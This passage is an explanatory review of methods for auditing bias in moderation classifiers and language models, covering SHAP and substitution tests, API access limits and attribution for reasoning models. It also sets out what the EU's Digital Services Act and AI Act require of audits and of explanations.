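*How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to audit five openly available general-purpose language models for bias, rather than deployed moderation systems. Borkan and colleagues audited toxicity models from the Perspective API by comparing the scores of real comments, which didn't require attribution.

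Dutta and colleagues replaced the group in hostile or stereotyped sentences, such as one ending "control the world", with a blank. They measured how much the remaining words contributed to the model's probability for each of 10 or 20 group names. For each sentence, they turned these contributions into shares that add up to 1, then averaged the shares over all sentences. An unbiased model should give every group the same average share, and the bias score measures how far the averages are from equal.

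The advantage is that the model doesn't have to write anything offensive. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 didn't comply when asked directly to fill in the blank, but the researchers could still compute scores for both models. Jews were among the three groups with the highest shares in four of the five models. The five models ranked in the same order on both sets of sentences, one of 100 and one of 900, and Llama 3 had the lowest bias score on each.

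However, a model can have stereotypes even if every group has the same average. The smaller set has ten sentences for each of ten groups. If a model linked each sentence to its original target equally strongly, the group averages would be equal and the bias score would be zero, even though the model had learned every stereotype.

The smaller set also provides only a weak guarantee of precision. For 100 sentences and ten groups, the paper's error formula gives a margin of 0.17 at 95% confidence, which is larger than the 0.10 share an unbiased model would give each group. The real error is probably much smaller because the formula covers the worst case, but the formula also assumes randomly drawn sentences, and the researchers selected these by hand. The agreement between the two sets is better evidence that the results are stable.

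In a moderation audit, finding that a model connects "control the world" with Jews doesn't show how the model uses that connection. The model might treat Jewish users' comments unfairly, or it might use the connection to recognise antisemitism. To find out which, an auditor would have to give the model comments to moderate and swap the groups in them.

### Weights, APIs and test environments

To compute a gradient, an auditor needs the model's weights or a provider willing to run the calculation. An API normally lets outsiders only send text to a system and receive its output, so an auditor using one can't make the tiny changes to an embedding that a gradient describes. That leaves methods that alter the words, such as occlusion, LIME, SHAP and substitution.

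These methods differ in how many model runs they need. For 10,000 comments of 25 words each, occlusion needs 260,000 runs, while substituting two other groups needs 30,000. If the API returns only the decision and not a probability, the auditor misses smaller effects. For example, a substitution that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the comment above a cut-off of 0.5, so the decision doesn't change.

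Access to the weights isn't enough either if the platform combines the classifier with a blocklist, a separate filter or cut-offs that vary by topic. Ideally, an auditor should have both the weights and a way to test the complete system.

The DSA requires audits of very large platforms, and the auditors have a right to much of this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, obliges platforms to give auditors access to all necessary data, IT systems and testing environments, and to help them run tests. An auditor could therefore ask a platform to run a backward pass in its test environment. Under the regulation, errors and omissions in a test environment count as possible misstatements by the platform. A simple check is to run logged comments through the environment and see whether it reproduces the original decisions.

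### Prompted and reasoning models

A platform can also moderate comments by prompting a general-purpose language model with its rules, the comment and a question. The auditor must then choose which output to explain. If the model answers "yes" or "no", the difference between the logits of these two words is a reasonable choice, but it doesn't cover longer answers. The prompt also adds many tokens that the saliency map can highlight instead of the comment. Rewording the prompt can change decisions even if the model stays the same, so the audit report should include the full prompt. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, partly because the output can vary between runs and computing gradients for very large models takes a lot of compute.

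Reasoning models, which Wang and colleagues left out of their study, cause a more basic difficulty because they write out intermediate steps before answering. If $x$ is the comment, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the label, the probability of the label is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

and its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial p(y\mid x)}{\partial x}=\sum_r\Big[p(r\mid x)\frac{\partial p(y\mid x,r)}{\partial x}+p(y\mid x,r)\frac{\partial p(r\mid x)}{\partial x}\Big]$$

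When a classifier writes out its reasoning before giving a label, an ordinary saliency map treats that reasoning as fixed. It therefore measures only the comment's direct effect on the label and misses any effect the comment has through the reasoning. For example, the word "Muslims" in a harmless comment might lead the model to write "so this is an attack on Muslims". The label follows almost automatically from that sentence, so the words in the comment get scores near zero, and an auditor relying on the map would wrongly conclude that the identity term had no influence.

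Swapping the group's name still works as a test, provided that the model writes new reasoning for the altered comment. If the auditor keeps the old reasoning, the test, like the map, misses any effect the name has through the reasoning. The decision may also vary between runs, so the auditor has to run each version repeatedly. For one comment, the auditor needs about 95 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 60% and 40%. If the claim concerns the whole system, it is better to spread the runs over many comments.

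Another option is to build the classifier so that an auditor can follow more of the decision. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile or derogatory. A decision tree, a short sequence of fixed rules, then turns the answers into a label. The researchers report lower accuracy than classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset, but more stable performance on other datasets.

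The path through the tree shows exactly how the ten answers produced the label, but not how the language model arrived at each answer, so those answers may still be biased. An auditor can test for this by swapping a group's name and seeing which answers change. If the answer on hostility changes from no to yes when "Christians" becomes "Muslims", the auditor has found the step where the unequal treatment arose.

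### What EU law requires

A saliency map wouldn't be enough to meet the DSA's requirement that platforms give reasons for moderation decisions. Under Article 17 in the text from the Council of the European Union, a platform that removes or demotes a post must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the legal or contractual rule, and why the post breaks it. A map could point to the relevant words but not explain why they break the rule. If the user complains, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software.

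Article 15 requires yearly reports on moderation that include the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, but exempts most small companies. It doesn't require separate error rates for social groups. Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms must also assess and reduce risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination and elections, taking their moderation systems into account. Article 37 requires these platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year.

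The European Commission's rules for these audits don't name saliency or any other explanation technique in their articles on methods, evidence and sampling. Audit evidence can be any information that supports the findings, so a saliency map could qualify. But the evidence as a whole must be relevant, sufficient and reliable enough to give a high, but not absolute, level of assurance. A saliency map would not meet that standard by itself if 22% of its flags were correct.

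Substitution fits the regulation's definition of a test, which includes measurements and experiments on algorithmic systems. Auditors must always test a platform's internal controls. They must also test its compliance with a particular duty if they have reasonable doubts about it or consider a test necessary. A suspicious map could contribute to such doubts, so saliency could help determine whether a test is legally required, much as it helps auditors choose what to test. Samples must represent minorities where this is relevant. If a group appears in 0.5% of comments, a random sample of 10,000 decisions would contain about 50 on that group, too few for a reliable error rate.

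An auditor may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to measure bias against particular groups of writers, for instance those who use a certain dialect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, extends the legal basis for processing such data to detect and correct bias. That basis previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. They may process the data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The relevant recital doesn't mention outside auditors, who would probably have to work through the platform.

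The AI Act also contains a limited right to an explanation (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, text as amended in July 2026). It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes recruitment, so the right could help a job applicant whom a text classifier rejected, but it probably doesn't help someone whose comment a toxicity classifier removed. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

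The rules for Annex III systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. This will probably delay the practical effect of Article 86 too.

How detailed an explanation under Article 86 must be is still unsettled. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that it should state which data the system used and how they led to the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights and challenge it. A saliency map of the applicant's own text could help show which data the system used. It would do little to reveal discrimination, because the applicant would also need to know how the system treats the same text from someone in another group.
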